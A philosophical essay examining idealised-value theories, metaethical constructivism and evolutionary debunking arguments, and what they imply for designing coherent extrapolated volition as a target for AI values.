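Some of the strangeness might come from treating galaxy Joe as a model to copy. *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (Jurjako, 2026) uses an example from the philosopher Michael Smith to separate following an ideal self's example from taking its advice. A man loses so badly at squash that he wants to hit his opponent with the racket. His fully rational self would walk over and shake hands, but if the furious man tried that, he might well hit his opponent. A good adviser would take his temper into account and tell him to leave the court politely. Galaxy Joe could likewise fit his advice to Joe as he is, which would prevent some bad recommendations. But that wouldn't settle whether to trust what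 galaxy Joe cares about, and his warning about the puppies is already advice.

Yudkowsky's preference for medium-distance extrapolation would rule out a being as remote as galaxy Joe, but the difficulty also arises for idealised selves much closer to the actual person. Carlsmith describes a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns, to her dismay, that it would convert her too. Should her idealised self have read it? Before reading it, she is inclined to call it brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it a more compelling vision of life. In another case, people who spend time in bliss-inducing machines come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive strong reward signals. These signals don't differ in kind from those that come with travel, good food or romantic love.

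On one test, an influence counts as mind-hacking if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, you have little reason to trust what he happened to convince you of. But people also become attached to whichever home town and family they grow up with, and few would call that mind-hacking. The egoist novel would not count as mind-hacking on this test, because it works through its particular content. The subjectivist also cannot use the usual reason for distrusting the orator, that his persuasiveness has no reliable connection with the truth.

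### Who or what picks the conditions

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the idealising conditions: without reference to the person's attitudes or practices, according to the attitudes and practices she actually has, or according to the ones she would have if idealised.

Full information is the most plausible condition to impose on someone without consulting her. It removes mistakes about means, such as the petrol drinker's. Idealisers usually want to correct more than this. Denny is inclined to buy a $10,000 grand piano although he knows that the money would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity. He would give it away if he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means. Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes that she didn't. Neither is mistaken about means, so to correct them a theorist has to favour vivid imagination over dull imagination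 in Denny's case, and Harriet's wish to be rid of her desire over the desire itself.

Carlsmith partly accepts another attraction of full information, that someone who knows everything has no reason to delay a decision in case she learns something new. But subjectivists typically hold that facts alone can't determine what anyone should want for its own sake. If so, a person torn between two ultimate aims could learn every fact and still be torn. Carlsmith also asks whether the owner of a dying dog, Fido, should consult the nearest galaxy-brained former Fido about whether to put him down. Most people would say no, and it isn't obvious why a galaxy-brained former human should have more authority over a human.

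The more detail a designer adds to the procedure, the more choices she has to defend. Many philosophers think that people should seek reflective equilibrium by adjusting their intuitions about cases and their general principles until the two fit. A designer who uses this method must decide how much simplicity should count against common sense. Carlsmith discusses a suggestion, for which he thanks Nick Beckstead, that we use whatever balance works in subjects such as physics and mathematics, where we can check the answers. But scientists may value simplicity because the truth in their field is often simple, and a subjectivist thinks there is no independent truth about values that simplicity could help us find. The same difficulty arises in choosing voting rules for a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different outlooks negotiate, and in preferring calm judgements to heated ones.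 Carlsmith concludes that such choices involve value judgements, which designers can't justify as privileged without referring back to the person whose values are being idealised.

Perhaps the person should choose the idealisation, as CEV suggests when it refers to "the people we wished we were". But people can also be divided about procedures. Telling them to resolve that conflict by the best procedure is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to vote on it using the best rule. In Carlsmith's example, the kind of moral parliament Bob would set up might depend on the weather or on what he had for breakfast. Even if someone has a settled view about procedures, there must be some reason to give it priority over their other desires. Harriet's cruel wish and her wish to be rid of it are both desires, and the second doesn't obviously take priority just because it is about the first.

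Using people's actual attitudes also carries their errors into the procedure. If Harriet's views about idealisation define her idealised self, then on this theory those views can't be mistaken. Some people would endorse a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and left them permanently deceived. Others would look at any pattern of pixels they were shown, including one that would reprogram them. We want to tell these people that they wouldn't choose such a procedure if they were more idealised.

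That reply appeals to idealised attitudes, so it is circular unless something else determines which idealisation to use. Requiring that the people a procedure produces approve of it rules out few procedures. Someone who brainwashed you into maximising paperclips could probably also get you to approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks leads to a regress. Suppose that what is valuable for Joe is whatever ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that another ten copies approved every step after thinking about each one for a thousand years. Carlsmith wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further layer of checking. In practice a person has to stop somewhere, and may reasonably defer to a process that is better than her present judgement. But the process in this theory is meant to determine what is valuable for Joe, so if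 the stopping point is arbitrary, what is valuable for him is arbitrary too.

Yudkowsky's sequence of methods combines actual and idealised attitudes. It avoids the circle by starting from the programmers' initial method, *I₀*, but a bad *I₀* could produce people who approve of bad later methods.

Carlsmith allows that many procedures might agree in the end, or that idealisers could tolerate some vagueness, as people do with the word "bald". None of his remotely plausible idealised selves wants to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can call those things mistakes without choosing one self over the others. This seems right, but even this limited agreement relies on a judgement about which changes are legitimate. Suitable brainwashing could produce a version of Carlsmith who does want to eat bricks, and he leaves that version out because he doesn't find it plausible.

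### Enoch's question

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) asks what reason subjectivists have to idealise. The watch analogy described earlier is his answer for the ordinary case, where we improve an instrument so that it tracks something independent of it. He then looks for a reason that someone who denies independent values could accept. As Sobel reports, Enoch grants for the sake of argument that idealised theories give plausible verdicts, but replies that many theories could do that, and a good one needs something more in its favour. People do try to imagine their options fully when they are unsure what is good for them, but Enoch thinks they do so because they believe, perhaps falsely, that this helps them discover values that are already there.

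A subjectivist might admit that ordinary thought about value assumes realism, and propose a revised way of thinking that keeps as much of the old one as possible. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't count against a theory of this kind. Sobel points out that Railton, Williams and other prominent idealisers offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession covers many of Enoch's likely targets.

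Sobel also gives a reason of his own, which the ice cream tasting illustrates. An idealised person needs an accurate idea of what each option would be like, including how it would feel to live through. Without one, Sobel says, her desire is in a sense for the option as she falsely imagines it. Idealisation therefore tracks independent facts about the option that are ordinary and non-evaluative. He doubts that subjectivists chose full information to get answers they already believed in, because nobody knows much about what a fully informed person would want.

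Enoch argues that subjectivists should favour actual desires by default, because they want a person's good to suit the person she is now. Sobel replies that a good needn't be alien to someone merely because she doesn't want it yet. For example, visitors to a town ask locals about restaurants, and nobody finds it threatening that the answers will give the visitors new desires.

This seems to me the best answer to Enoch on knowledge.

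It justifies much less of what CEV's designers need. An accurate forecast of the options gives no reason to make Fred less hateful, or to bring him closer to his own ideal of himself. Sobel also pointed out limits to forecasting in earlier work. Someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone. And a taster who cleanses her palate remains the same taster, but nobody could give Joe an accurate grasp of the mirror world without turning him into someone very different. Enoch replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

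Jurjako defends idealisation on different grounds. On his account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact when she is rational. He compares this with the view that green is whatever ordinary perceivers judge to be green in normal light. On that view, someone can misjudge a colour under a street lamp, and Jurjako thinks idealisation is justified because it allows for error about reasons in the same way. Attila Tanyi objects that nothing very important changes when we revise our view of colour, whereas reasons might lose their authority altogether. Jurjako isn't worried, partly because he doesn't try to define rationality in wholly non-normative terms. He starts with something close to the effective pursuit of one's ends and lets people refine it through experience and dealings with one another. This is reasonable, but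 it means that the idealising conditions draw on standards people already hold.

Dale Dorsey goes further than either of them and argues that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

### The standpoint argument

The charge that idealisers secretly need a standpoint outside all reasons can be set out in steps:

1. Many changes to a person alter her values, but only some of them give the changed person authority over what is valuable for her now.
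2. Anyone who relies on an idealised value procedure therefore needs a justification for using one operation *I* rather than another.
3. The justification either draws on reasons the chooser already accepts or draws on none.
4. If it draws on reasons she already accepts, the outcome has no more authority than those reasons, which depend on contingent practices and may be wrong.
5. If it draws on none, she needs a reason-independent standpoint.
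6. Nobody can occupy a reason-independent standpoint.
7. So no idealised value procedure has more authority than the contingent reasons its chooser started with.

The brainwashing cases make Premise 1 hard to deny. Jurjako's critic Regan Reitsma prefers a theory on which any basic desire a person actually has can give her a reason. Such a theory does not need to give authority to a changed version of her, but it also leaves no idealised value procedure to defend.

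Premise 2, that someone has to justify the choice of *I*, is easier to dispute in metaethics than in engineering. Jurjako separates what reasons are from how we find out which ones we have. Since a theory of what reasons are is descriptive, he could say that nobody chooses *I*, just as nobody had to choose normal light before grass could be green. The builders of an AI do choose *I*, and people who would fare badly under their choice can ask them to justify it.

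Carlsmith's positive view gives a reason to doubt premise 3, which divides justifications into those that draw on accepted reasons and those that draw on none. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self and whatever parts of him would lead to it. He thinks people must at some point make choices that create a standard rather than conform to one. The chooser has reasons that leave the matter open, but she isn't indifferent, as she would be between two identical bales of hay. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of such choices. If they exist, the chooser doesn't need to stand outside all reasons, but the procedure loses the authority that many idealisers wanted it to have. Carlsmith accepts this, and treats his imagined selves as advisers whom he may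 or may not follow.

Williams gives the best-known support for premise 6, the claim that nobody can occupy the outside standpoint. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he looks for an Archimedean point in ethics, something even a sceptic is committed to that would show him he is wrong to reject ethical life. He examines Aristotle's appeal to human well-being and Kant's appeal to rational agency, and finds that neither provides one. He argues that a person who steps back from her desires to reflect on them is still the person who has them, and that stepping back doesn't make the harmony of everyone's interests her basic interest. Williams makes a similar point about ideal observers. An observer who is merely informed and impartial has no reason to choose anything, so theorists have to give him a further motive. Unless that motive is benevolent, he might as well frustrate as many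 preferences as possible.

Williams also questions a condition that many idealisers treat as neutral, that people make their values explicit, consistent and open to justification in argument. He denied that rationality requires this, since people can resolve conflicts between values rationally without any such system. *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?* (Cueni and Queloz 2021) traces the demand instead to public life in large modern societies. Citizens who don't know an official personally can't rely on personal trust, so they need stated principles to check that her decisions are reasonable and impartial. If this is right, an *I* that makes people's values fully consistent extends a standard from public administration to a person's whole life. There may be good reasons to do that, but they would be ones that people in such societies already accept.

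John McDowell adds a difficulty about applying evaluative words at all. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he draws on Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to add two and, on reaching 1,000, writes 1,004, then 1,008. The pupil thinks he is going on in the same way. His earlier answers fit both his rule and ours, and he could misunderstand any further explanation too. McDowell argues that the rest of us continue the series alike because we share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, with no further mechanism behind it.

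McDowell doubts that evaluative words such as "courageous" can always be separated into a neutral description and an attitude, as some philosophers think. If they could, an outsider could learn the description and apply the word correctly without understanding the attitude. But the acts that a community calls courageous may have nothing in common that anyone could pick out without at least trying to see the point of admiring them. In that case, an outsider who didn't try couldn't extend the word to new cases. If "bias" and "really understanding" are partly evaluative, as Carlsmith suspects the second may be, someone with no evaluative outlook couldn't apply the idealising conditions even if we gave her the right words for them.

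### Rebuilding the ship at sea

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to occupy the standpoint that premise 6 rules out. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), he argues that no argument would convince every possible mind, because for any mind that accepts an argument one could in principle build another that doesn't. *Created Already in Motion* (2008) discusses Lewis Carroll's dialogue in which a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument, and every rule of inference that Achilles adds to them, but never draws the conclusion. Yudkowsky concludes that a mind has to begin with some tendency to draw inferences and some tendency to be moved by one thing rather than another. No argument could give these tendencies to a mind that started with nothing. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), he says that he can question any of his principles, including his preference for simple explanations,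 but only with the mind and methods he has at the time.

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never start again in dry dock with the best materials. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on the others. McDowell later used the same image for ethical reflection. The image counts against premise 4, the claim that a procedure has no more authority than the reasons its chooser began with. Doctors, for example, once bled patients for all kinds of illness. Later doctors trained in the same profession compared results and stopped bleeding patients for most of those illnesses. Their conclusion came from a contingent practice that had been badly wrong, but it still deserves more trust than the beliefs it replaced.

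A critic can fairly object that patients get better or die whatever doctors think, but if there are no independent truths about value, it is unclear what would show that our values need repair. Possible signs include regret, a conflict between two of your commitments, or finding that you can't justify your treatment of other people to them. We can recognise these as trouble by standards we already have, and often they are enough. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests taking small steps, with people at each step endorsing the next, and starting with obvious gains such as removing the risk of destructive conflict. People could often trust their improved selves to judge later steps better than they could. But the commenter adds that even simple steps involve value judgements, and that the easy improvements soon run out, leaving hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best.

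Premise 4 is therefore false of a procedure that someone uses to improve on her present judgement. It has more force against idealising subjectivism when the theory tries to explain *all* of a person's reasons by what her idealised self would value. The person needs reasons for choosing the idealisation *I*, but on this theory those reasons count only because her idealised self would endorse them, and which self is the idealised one depends on the choice of *I*. The subjectivist can reply that the reasons and the self support each other, but the same is true of the man who was brainwashed into maximising paperclips. To distinguish the two cases, the subjectivist can most plausibly add that one chain of changes began with the person's present concerns and stayed responsive to them. That amounts to giving some of those concerns authority before any idealisation takes place.

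### What an engineer still has to specify

An engineer who builds coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has to say in advance what the system should treat as knowing more, and how it should tell an improvement in a person from damage. If the system predicts that a novel would turn an altruist into an egoist, it has to classify the change as learning or as tampering. People can use the phrase "if we knew more" without having settled this, because they expect to recognise the difference when they see it, as sailors rebuilding a ship at sea can judge each plank when they come to it. A system that extrapolates billions of people can't stop to ask them about each step.

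McDowell's argument suggests that the engineer won't find a neutral definition of "insight" to write into the code, but she may not need one. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral words from a limited number of examples, so the examples must contain a pattern they can pick up. A machine could also learn the pattern from many human judgements about persuasion, manipulation and good advice, without anyone stating it as a rule. Such a system would be working from inside human practices, at least in the sense that human judgements had shaped its own.

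As Wittgenstein's pupil shows, past examples guide a learner only where people agree on how to extend them, and people have no agreed way to extend them to galaxy Joe. If one trained system judged his mirror world to be an insight, and another with the same record on familiar cases judged it to be the product of a damaged mind, no existing practice would show which had followed human usage correctly. The standpoint charge therefore survives in a narrower form. The engineer doesn't need to stand outside all reasons, but she has to build a system that will decide cases her available reasons leave open.

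How serious this is depends on how many such cases the system decides. Cueni and Queloz distinguish demands for justification by who must decide, which cases they must decide, and who must be able to make sense of the decision. The strongest version requires everyone to decide every conceivable case consistently, in terms that make sense to anyone. They note that even the US Supreme Court faces a much weaker demand, since it decides only actual cases that reach it, tries to settle as few future cases as it can, and must justify itself only to the citizens of one country. A superintelligence acting for all of humanity would come much closer to the strongest version.

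Designers could ease the demand by having the system take small, reversible steps and leave unfamiliar cases to people as they arise. CEV's fail-safes and its replaceable first system partly do this. But the Last Judge has to approve the outcome in advance and can judge it only by present standards.

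## How constructivism tries to ground values from within

An idealising subjectivist has to let some of a person's present concerns count before idealising that person. Constructivists try to explain why those concerns count without appealing to values that exist independently of us. They argue that anyone who values something thereby accepts certain standards, by which their other values can be correct or mistaken.

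Suppose Ana thinks she has conclusive reason to go to her daughter's concert tonight. She knows she will miss it unless she leaves work by five, yet she insists she has no reason to leave by then. We can see that Ana has made a mistake without settling whether concerts are valuable. Sharon Street holds that seeing a reason to take the necessary means is part of thinking you have conclusive reason to do something, just as having a child is part of being a parent. The standard Ana fails to meet therefore comes from her own judgment that she has conclusive reason to go.

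The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines the view more generally: any truths about what we ought to do or value depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions, not on facts independent of that agreement. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls her version procedural realism. She thinks moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. Other realists think a procedure is correct because it leads to answers that were already true.

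Constructivists disagree about how much the procedure matters. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, rejects the usual procedural description of the view and instead describes it in terms of the valuer's practical standpoint. Southwood (2018) rejects both descriptions and gives the central role to standards of correct reasoning. If Street is right, a procedure such as long reflection can help people discover what already follows from their values, but it has no authority of its own.

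### Korsgaard's argument for the value of humanity

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard tries to show that everyone who acts for reasons is committed to morality. She begins with the human ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives us a reason to act.

Her example of a lawyer shows how hard it is to stop asking whether a motive gives us a reason to act. The lawyer's rich client has died and left his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a later, valid will that leaves everything to a nephew who will spend it on beer and comic books. She could easily suppress it. She hates injustice, but she has read David Hume and accepts his explanation that she feels this way because unjust acts generally damage the system of justice. This act would stay secret and do only good, so she sees no reason to act on her disapproval and is tempted to do whatever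 is most useful. But she doesn't believe that usefulness is valuable in itself either. It is also just something that happens to move her, so she can ask whether it gives her a reason to act.

Korsgaard's way out of this regress has roughly seven steps:

1. A person who reflects can't simply act on her strongest impulse. She has to decide whether it gives her a reason.
2. To decide, she needs a principle. She could question any principle that came from outside her will, even from one of her own desires, so she has to adopt a principle as her own law.
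3. Which principle she adopts depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as "mother" or "doctor".
4. She could give up most of these identities, but she has to have some. Without any she would have no reasons, and she couldn't act at all.
5. Her need for an identity doesn't come from being a mother or a doctor. It comes from being human, which for Korsgaard means being a reflective animal that needs reasons to act.
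6. So whenever she acts on one of her identities, she treats her humanity as a source of reasons, and she must value it.
7. Reasons are public, so she must value humanity in other people as well.

The law in step 2 could be almost anything, such as to follow the desire of the moment or to serve one's own interests over a whole life. Korsgaard therefore distinguishes the bare requirement to act on some law, which she calls the categorical imperative, from the moral law, under which we must act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to follow together in a workable system of cooperation. She needs the later steps to get from the first to the second. A Mafioso has a practical identity too, with its own loyalties and obligations. If the argument works, he can't keep that identity once he reflects on it, because it conflicts with the value of humanity, on which all his identities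 depend.

The critics in the Stanford Encyclopedia's survey mostly contest step 6, the move from needing reasons to valuing one's humanity. Nothing may be valuable to us without our humanity, but a condition of value need not be valuable itself. Medicine is valuable only because people fall ill, for example, yet illness isn't valuable. Korsgaard can answer that humanity is more than a background condition, because people *confer* value on their ends by choosing them. But being able to confer value doesn't show that someone has value, just as a registrar can marry a couple without being married herself. Other critics suspect that Korsgaard fills this gap by assuming, as a realist would, that humanity is valuable anyway.

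Korsgaard replies that the regress stops at principles that are constitutive of rational activity, meaning that nobody could engage in it without them. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, she also words the step differently, saying that when we take what is good for us to be good absolutely, and so worth pursuing, we *express* the value that we necessarily place on ourselves. Worded this way, the step no longer involves inferring our value from a condition. But Korsgaard has to show that a person cannot pursue what is good for them while thinking it good only for them.

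That difficulty carries over to step 7, the extension to other people. An egoist can grant that her humanity matters to her and yours matters to you, and still see no reason to help you. Korsgaard answers that reasons can't be private, any more than the meanings of words can. If I call out your name in the street, I give you a reason to stop, and you would find it hard to hear the call as mere noise. People do respond to one another in this way, but it doesn't follow that someone who responded less would be contradicting herself.

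### Street and the coherent Caligula

Street thinks that nothing about morality follows merely from valuing things, and that what people have reason to do depends on the values they happen to start with. To test one of a person's value judgements, we set it aside and work out what all their other value judgements imply, given the facts. If it conflicts with what they imply, it is mistaken.

Walden (2018), in *Practical Reason Not as Such*, shows how undemanding Street's standards are. Under these standards, anyone who values an end values the necessary means to it, anyone who values a thing under one description values it under another, and anyone who values everything of a certain kind values each example. Street counts a judgement as correct unless it violates these standards, so a judgement and its opposite can both be correct for the same person. In *V(I(s))*, Street's *s* is all of a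 person's value judgements except the one under test. Street's *I* corrects factual errors and inconsistencies, and it makes the person kinder or calmer only if the person's other values require it.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard posed a hard case for this view by imagining a Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer. He is *ideally coherent*, meaning that he knows the relevant facts, reasons without error and has no other value that conflicts with his cruelty. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street accepts that this Caligula is making no mistake, that he has most reason to torture people, and that further reflection would not give him a reason to stop.

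Street thinks this becomes easier to accept once we imagine such a person in detail, because he would be far stranger than the short description suggests. Cruel people usually also value friendship, admiration or safety, and their cruelty often damages these. Our reasons for stopping Caligula come from our own values, so we can lock him up without first proving to him that he is wrong. But his victims may want to say that he has a reason not to torture them, whatever he wants, and Street's view rules this out.

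She accepts this problem partly because she thinks realism has a worse one. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than those who didn't, whether or not caring for children was independently good. If selection had nothing to do with independent truths about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. A realist could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who grasped those truths. But we can explain why caring parents had more descendants without mentioning them, and Street thinks the simpler explanation is better science.

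Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate such arguments with an example. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a justification for it.

Constructivists expect values to have a history of this kind. They hold that if evolution had given us different attitudes, different things would have been valuable for us, and we would not have missed any further truth. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, and suggested that the unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. A realist can say that these people are wrong, but Street can say so only if killing their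 brothers conflicts with something else they value.

### Walden on duels and queues

Walden thinks that Korsgaard and Street both assume that the grounds of correct values lie in practical reason "as such", which every rational agent has, or in the contingent attitudes of particular people. He argues that other features of people also help to determine their reasons.

He imagines Igor, who lives in an honour culture and has just been insulted. Constructivists would presumably say that Igor has a reason to challenge the man who insulted him to a duel. By Street's standards, he has one if the challenge is a *necessary* means to keeping his honour, but it isn't. Igor might persuade his neighbours that duelling is a mistake, or find a clever way to humiliate the man. Street could credit Igor with enough further attitudes, about every alternative and its likely results, to make the challenge his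 best option. But Igor probably holds few of these attitudes, and he sees at once what he has to do.

Walden explains this with the idea of a schema, a cluster of shared concepts, beliefs and attitudes that people absorb from their culture and use to interpret their choices. Because Igor has absorbed the honour schema, he doesn't treat speeches and clever tricks as serious options, and among the options he does take seriously, a challenge really is necessary. Similarly, if Igor wants tea on his way to an appointment and finds a long queue at the café, he faces a conflict between having tea and being on time, although he could push in. This is true even if he doubts the value of queues and doesn't care what people think of him.

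On this account, Igor's reasons follow from his values only within a background framework. Walden compares such frameworks to the paradigms described by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, which scientists use to decide which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. Observation and logic alone leave infinitely many theories open, so scientists need something more to choose among them. Walden thinks people need something similar to get from their values to their reasons.

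These frameworks are thoroughly social. If Igor were the only person who had ever queued, he would be acting on a private whim rather than following a norm. Walden compares schemas to grammar, which varies between languages even though speakers don't choose it the way they choose what to say. He also includes human bodies among the background factors, since someone who wants a sip of tea doesn't consider every logically possible way of getting it and then rule out teleportation.

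Walden then applies the idea to morality. People who grow up in a moral community learn to see a coat as someone's property and a remark as a promise, and petty theft rarely occurs to them as an option. He concludes that in such cases they have no reason to steal, whatever they want. He doesn't claim this holds everywhere, since communities differ and a professional burglar can train himself to see things differently.

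But a person can have a reason to take an option she doesn't see. A woman who grew up believing that wives should obey their husbands may never consider refusing hers, even though much of what she values gives her reason to. Walden says that someone who comes to reject a schema must retrain her habits of thought as well as change her mind. That is good advice, but it seems natural to say that the woman had a reason to refuse before she retrained.

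Schafer (2022), in *Practical Understanding, Rationality, and Social Critique*, argues that participants can criticise such a practice on something like its own terms. In his view, social practices aim at a shared understanding of what to do, so people can fault a practice for failing to provide one. Igor's neighbours could ask why being the better shot should make a man more honourable. If nobody in the community can answer, the neighbours have a complaint that does not rely on outsiders' values.

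Walden's account also creates a problem for idealisation. If a designer gave Igor full information and made every option vivid to him, Igor would take the speeches and clever tricks seriously, and the challenge would no longer be necessary. On most idealising accounts, this would free Igor from an error, but on Walden's it would remove part of what gave him his reasons. The designer must then decide whether to keep the honour schema as part of Igor's way of reasoning or remove it as a bias.

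### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard defends her argument by appealing to what agency essentially involves, a strategy called constitutivism. A house has to provide shelter, so we can criticise a leaking house by a standard that comes from what houses are. Korsgaard thinks agents similarly have to meet the standards of practical reason to be agents.

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch objects that such a standard matters only to someone who has a reason to be an agent. Chess players aim at checkmate, but someone who moves the pieces without caring about it may not mind being told that she isn't really playing chess. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, who is very like an agent and does things very like actions, but lacks the aim the constitutivist says is essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that she isn't really acting, the shmagent can ask why she should prefer acting to what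 she is already doing.

Luca Ferrero answered in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) that agency differs from chess. We can stop playing chess and go on deliberating, but any activity we took up in place of agency would still be something we do as agents. Asking for a reason to be an agent is also an exercise of agency, so nobody can ask for one from outside agency. His reply resembles the claim that nobody can stand outside all reasons, but Ferrero uses the point to defend a set of standards.

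Enoch responded in *Shmagency, Revisited* (2011) that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to win it. Someone who could not stop playing chess might still see no point in checkmate, even though checkmate is the aim of the game. Enoch can reason as an agent, without speaking as a shmagent, and still ask why the aims that come with agency should have authority.

Ferrero's reply is most convincing when the constitutive aim is very thin. A shmagent who lacks Street's means–end standard hardly seems possible, because it is hard to imagine someone who pursues goals but never cares about the means to them. It is much easier to imagine someone who plans, reflects and corrects her mistakes without valuing humanity. Korsgaard could refuse to call this person an agent, but she would go on planning as before. Inescapability therefore gives much more support to standards that almost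 nobody disputes than to the ones Korsgaard needs for morality.

### What Rawls leaves unconstructed

John Rawls, whose 1980 lectures brought the word "constructivism" into moral theory, claimed less for his procedure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes the best-known form of that procedure, the original position. Free and equal citizens agree on terms of social cooperation behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they are or what they deeply care about. The principles they would choose are the principles of justice.

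The veil stops a rich citizen from favouring low taxes because she is rich. But someone had to decide that wealth should not influence the choice, and that the parties should count as free and equal. Rawls conceded this. In *Themes in Kant's Moral Philosophy* (1989), he wrote that Kant's procedure for testing principles is "simply laid out" rather than constructed, and in *Political Liberalism* (1993), he said the same of the original position. A theorist constructs the principles of justice, but she lays out the procedure from ideas that she and her readers already hold, including the ideas of citizens as free and equal and of society as a fair system of cooperation. If the principles conflict with judgements they hold firmly, she can revise either the principles or the set-up.

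Rawls could make the concession because he was trying to solve a practical problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wanted citizens with different moral views to be able to settle political disputes without accusing one another of blindness to the moral truth. A procedure drawn from ideas they share can serve that purpose, even if it has no authority over people who don't share them. Igor's neighbours, who rank men by honour, may see no reason to imagine themselves behind a veil that hides their rank.

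Yudkowsky's programmers are in a similar position when they use their own judgement to choose *I₀*, the first method of extrapolation. But CEV's later revisions take place inside a prediction, whereas Rawls revises his procedure publicly, so readers can object at each stage.

### Whom the results bind

Even if CEV worked and humanity's extrapolated wishes agreed, constructivists would still disagree about who has reason to accept the result. Two outsiders, Caligula and Carlsmith's paperclip-maximising robot Clippy, help to test their answers.

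On Korsgaard's view, some of the result binds both of them. By "humanity" she means the capacity to reflect and act for reasons, so a machine could have it. If Clippy has it, Clippy must value it both in itself and in us, and so has a reason not to turn us into paperclips. We would also have to value it in Clippy. A CEV that took only human beings as its input could then wrongly allow people to treat reflective machines as mere equipment. But respect for reflective agents is only a small part of what people want from the future, and Clippy would have no reason to want hospitals or string quartets.

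Street's version gives the result much less authority, because it binds each person only so far as it follows from her own values. It doesn't bind Clippy at all, since the robot values only paperclips. The limit also applies to ordinary people, because CEV combines billions of volitions into one answer, while on Street's view an answer is correct only relative to an individual's standpoint. Someone whose coherent values differ from the combined answer has in effect been outvoted, but that doesn't make her mistaken. She may still have good reasons to go along with it, such as wanting peace with everyone else.

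Walden's view lies between these. In *One and the Same Reason*, Walden (2011) distinguishes two levels of norms. Norms of reasoning, including the norm of treating disagreement from another perspective as some reason to revise a judgement, bind every rational creature. More specific norms come from agency, which Walden thinks human beings create together through their actions, and which commits them to negotiating with one another. These norms bind all actual human beings, but not necessarily other kinds of rational creatures. On his later account, it would also matter which schemas an artificial agent had absorbed. A system trained on human writing might have learned a good deal about promises and property, but it would still lack the body that shapes much of human reasoning.

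All of these answers presuppose that the machine has a point of view from which it values things. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes that an AI has an ethics of its own only if it can work out its own moral principles, intends to act on them, and revises them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu denies that current language models meet the first condition, because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next token (roughly a word or piece of a word). This reason is weak, because how a model produces text doesn't settle what it can work out in the process.

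An AI's safety depends less on whether these values bind it than on whether it will act on them. Korsgaard's Mafioso has reasons to reform but may never do so. Even if Clippy had a reason to spare us, its programmers would be foolish to rely on Clippy acting on it. An AI built to carry out CEV, on the other hand, could do so reliably without being the kind of thing that has reasons. Constructivism can instead offer CEV an explanation of why people should accept what the AI does, though on Street's view that explanation may differ from person to person.

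### Evolution, data and the choice of procedure

Evolutionary debunking arguments could undermine attempts to give an AI good values. Dale and Saad consider an ambitious version, according to which evolution has left all our values deeply mistaken in ways we can't correct. A designer might respond by telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, whatever it is. But the argument also casts doubt on her judgement that this is the right instruction, because that is a value judgement too.

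Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism fully solves this problem. Constructivism lets human attitudes determine the moral facts, which seems to leave nothing for evolution to have steered us away from. But they argue that constructivism is itself a claim about the nature of morality, and its defenders usually take it to be true whatever anyone thinks, so evolution might have distorted our judgement about it too. This worry is fairly weak as it stands. Selection obviously favoured ancestors who fed their children, but it is hard to see why it would have pushed them towards or away from constructivism.

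Their other worry is stronger. Suppose the moral facts are whatever people would settle on after reflecting with full information, and someone believes that wasting food is always wrong. If fully informed people would drop that belief partly because of how it evolved, then evidence that it evolved that way is evidence against the belief, even if constructivism is true. The same applies to CEV, because people who "knew more" would know where their values came from and might abandon some as a result.

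Dale and Saad also trace the effects on the rest of a procedure. If humans turn out to be biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation open to our ancestors, learning this could undermine a decision to exclude digital minds from the input. If our ideas of fairness survived because they helped groups cooperate, that may affect which procedures we should regard as fair.

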